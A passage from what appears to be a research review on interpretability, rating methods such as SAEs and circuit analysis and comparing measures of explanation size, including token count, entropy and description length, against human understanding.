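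They use the framework to rate methods by the virtues each one rewards. Clustering similar inputs compresses a model's behaviour and gives testable predictions, but no causal mechanism. SAEs do well on accuracy and simplicity, but some of their active features barely affect the model's output and so act as free parameters. Circuit analysis, which traces how particular parts of a network produce a behaviour, is causal and testable but usually treats each circuit in isolation. Compact proofs, which do well under the framework, reward both accuracy and simplicity. None of these methods makes much use of general laws.

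These ratings are two researchers' judgements, made using a written rubric. They assess methods, not how well particular explanations performed. We also think the framework gives description length too much credit. It credits MDL-SAEs, which Ayonrinde helped to develop, with avoiding unwanted feature splitting, but the shortest code can still include such splitting when two concepts occur together often enough.

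### Shortness and human understanding

Research on explainable AI covers many types of model and explanation, and its measures of shortness vary more. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 sources that propose automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Of the 51 sources in the group for explanation size, some count the rules in a rule set or the leaves of a decision tree, and others count the input features with nonzero scores. Several use the entropy of the scores, and a few use the size of the explanation as a computer file. The review suggests counting words or sentences for written explanations, but lists no source that does so.

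Token count, entropy and description length can disagree about which of two highlights is smaller. Suppose one highlight spreads its weight equally over three tokens, while another puts 91 per cent on one token and 1 per cent on each of nine others. The first has fewer tokens, 3 against 10, but the second has lower entropy, 0.72 bits against 1.58. Naming the highlighted tokens in a passage of 150 takes 19 bits for the first and 50 for the second, so the first is also smaller by description length.

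The usual argument for measuring an explanation's size is that people can take in only a limited amount of information. Dembinsky and colleagues call these measures useful proxies that can't replace testing whether an explanation is accessible or helpful to people. They also rank conciseness below fidelity, because a short explanation that misrepresents the model is worthless. Their review excludes work that evaluates explanations only with people, so it can't show how well size predicts understanding.

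We found no human study that compares the description length of explanations with how well people understand them. The code-length test of highlights that Sun describes uses a small network as the learner, and the evidence that strokes are easier to understand than whole digits came from researchers looking at pictures. Asking people which explanation they prefer would not be enough to measure understanding. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, which they often do not examine.

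A better study would have people use the explanation to predict the network's behaviour. Participants could read a neuron's label, give a probability that the neuron fires on each new token, and receive a score in bits. In our first example, the label "fires after a digit" had a net saving of 321 bits over 1,000 tokens, assuming that the receiver applied it perfectly. If a person is instead right on 95 per cent of tokens and always gives their answer a probability of 95 per cent, the residual is 286 bits and the net saving is 143. If both figures are 80 per cent, the residual is 722 bits, more than the 469 needed with no explanation at all. The study would also have to record how long people took, since two labels could save the same number of bits while one takes ten times as long to apply.
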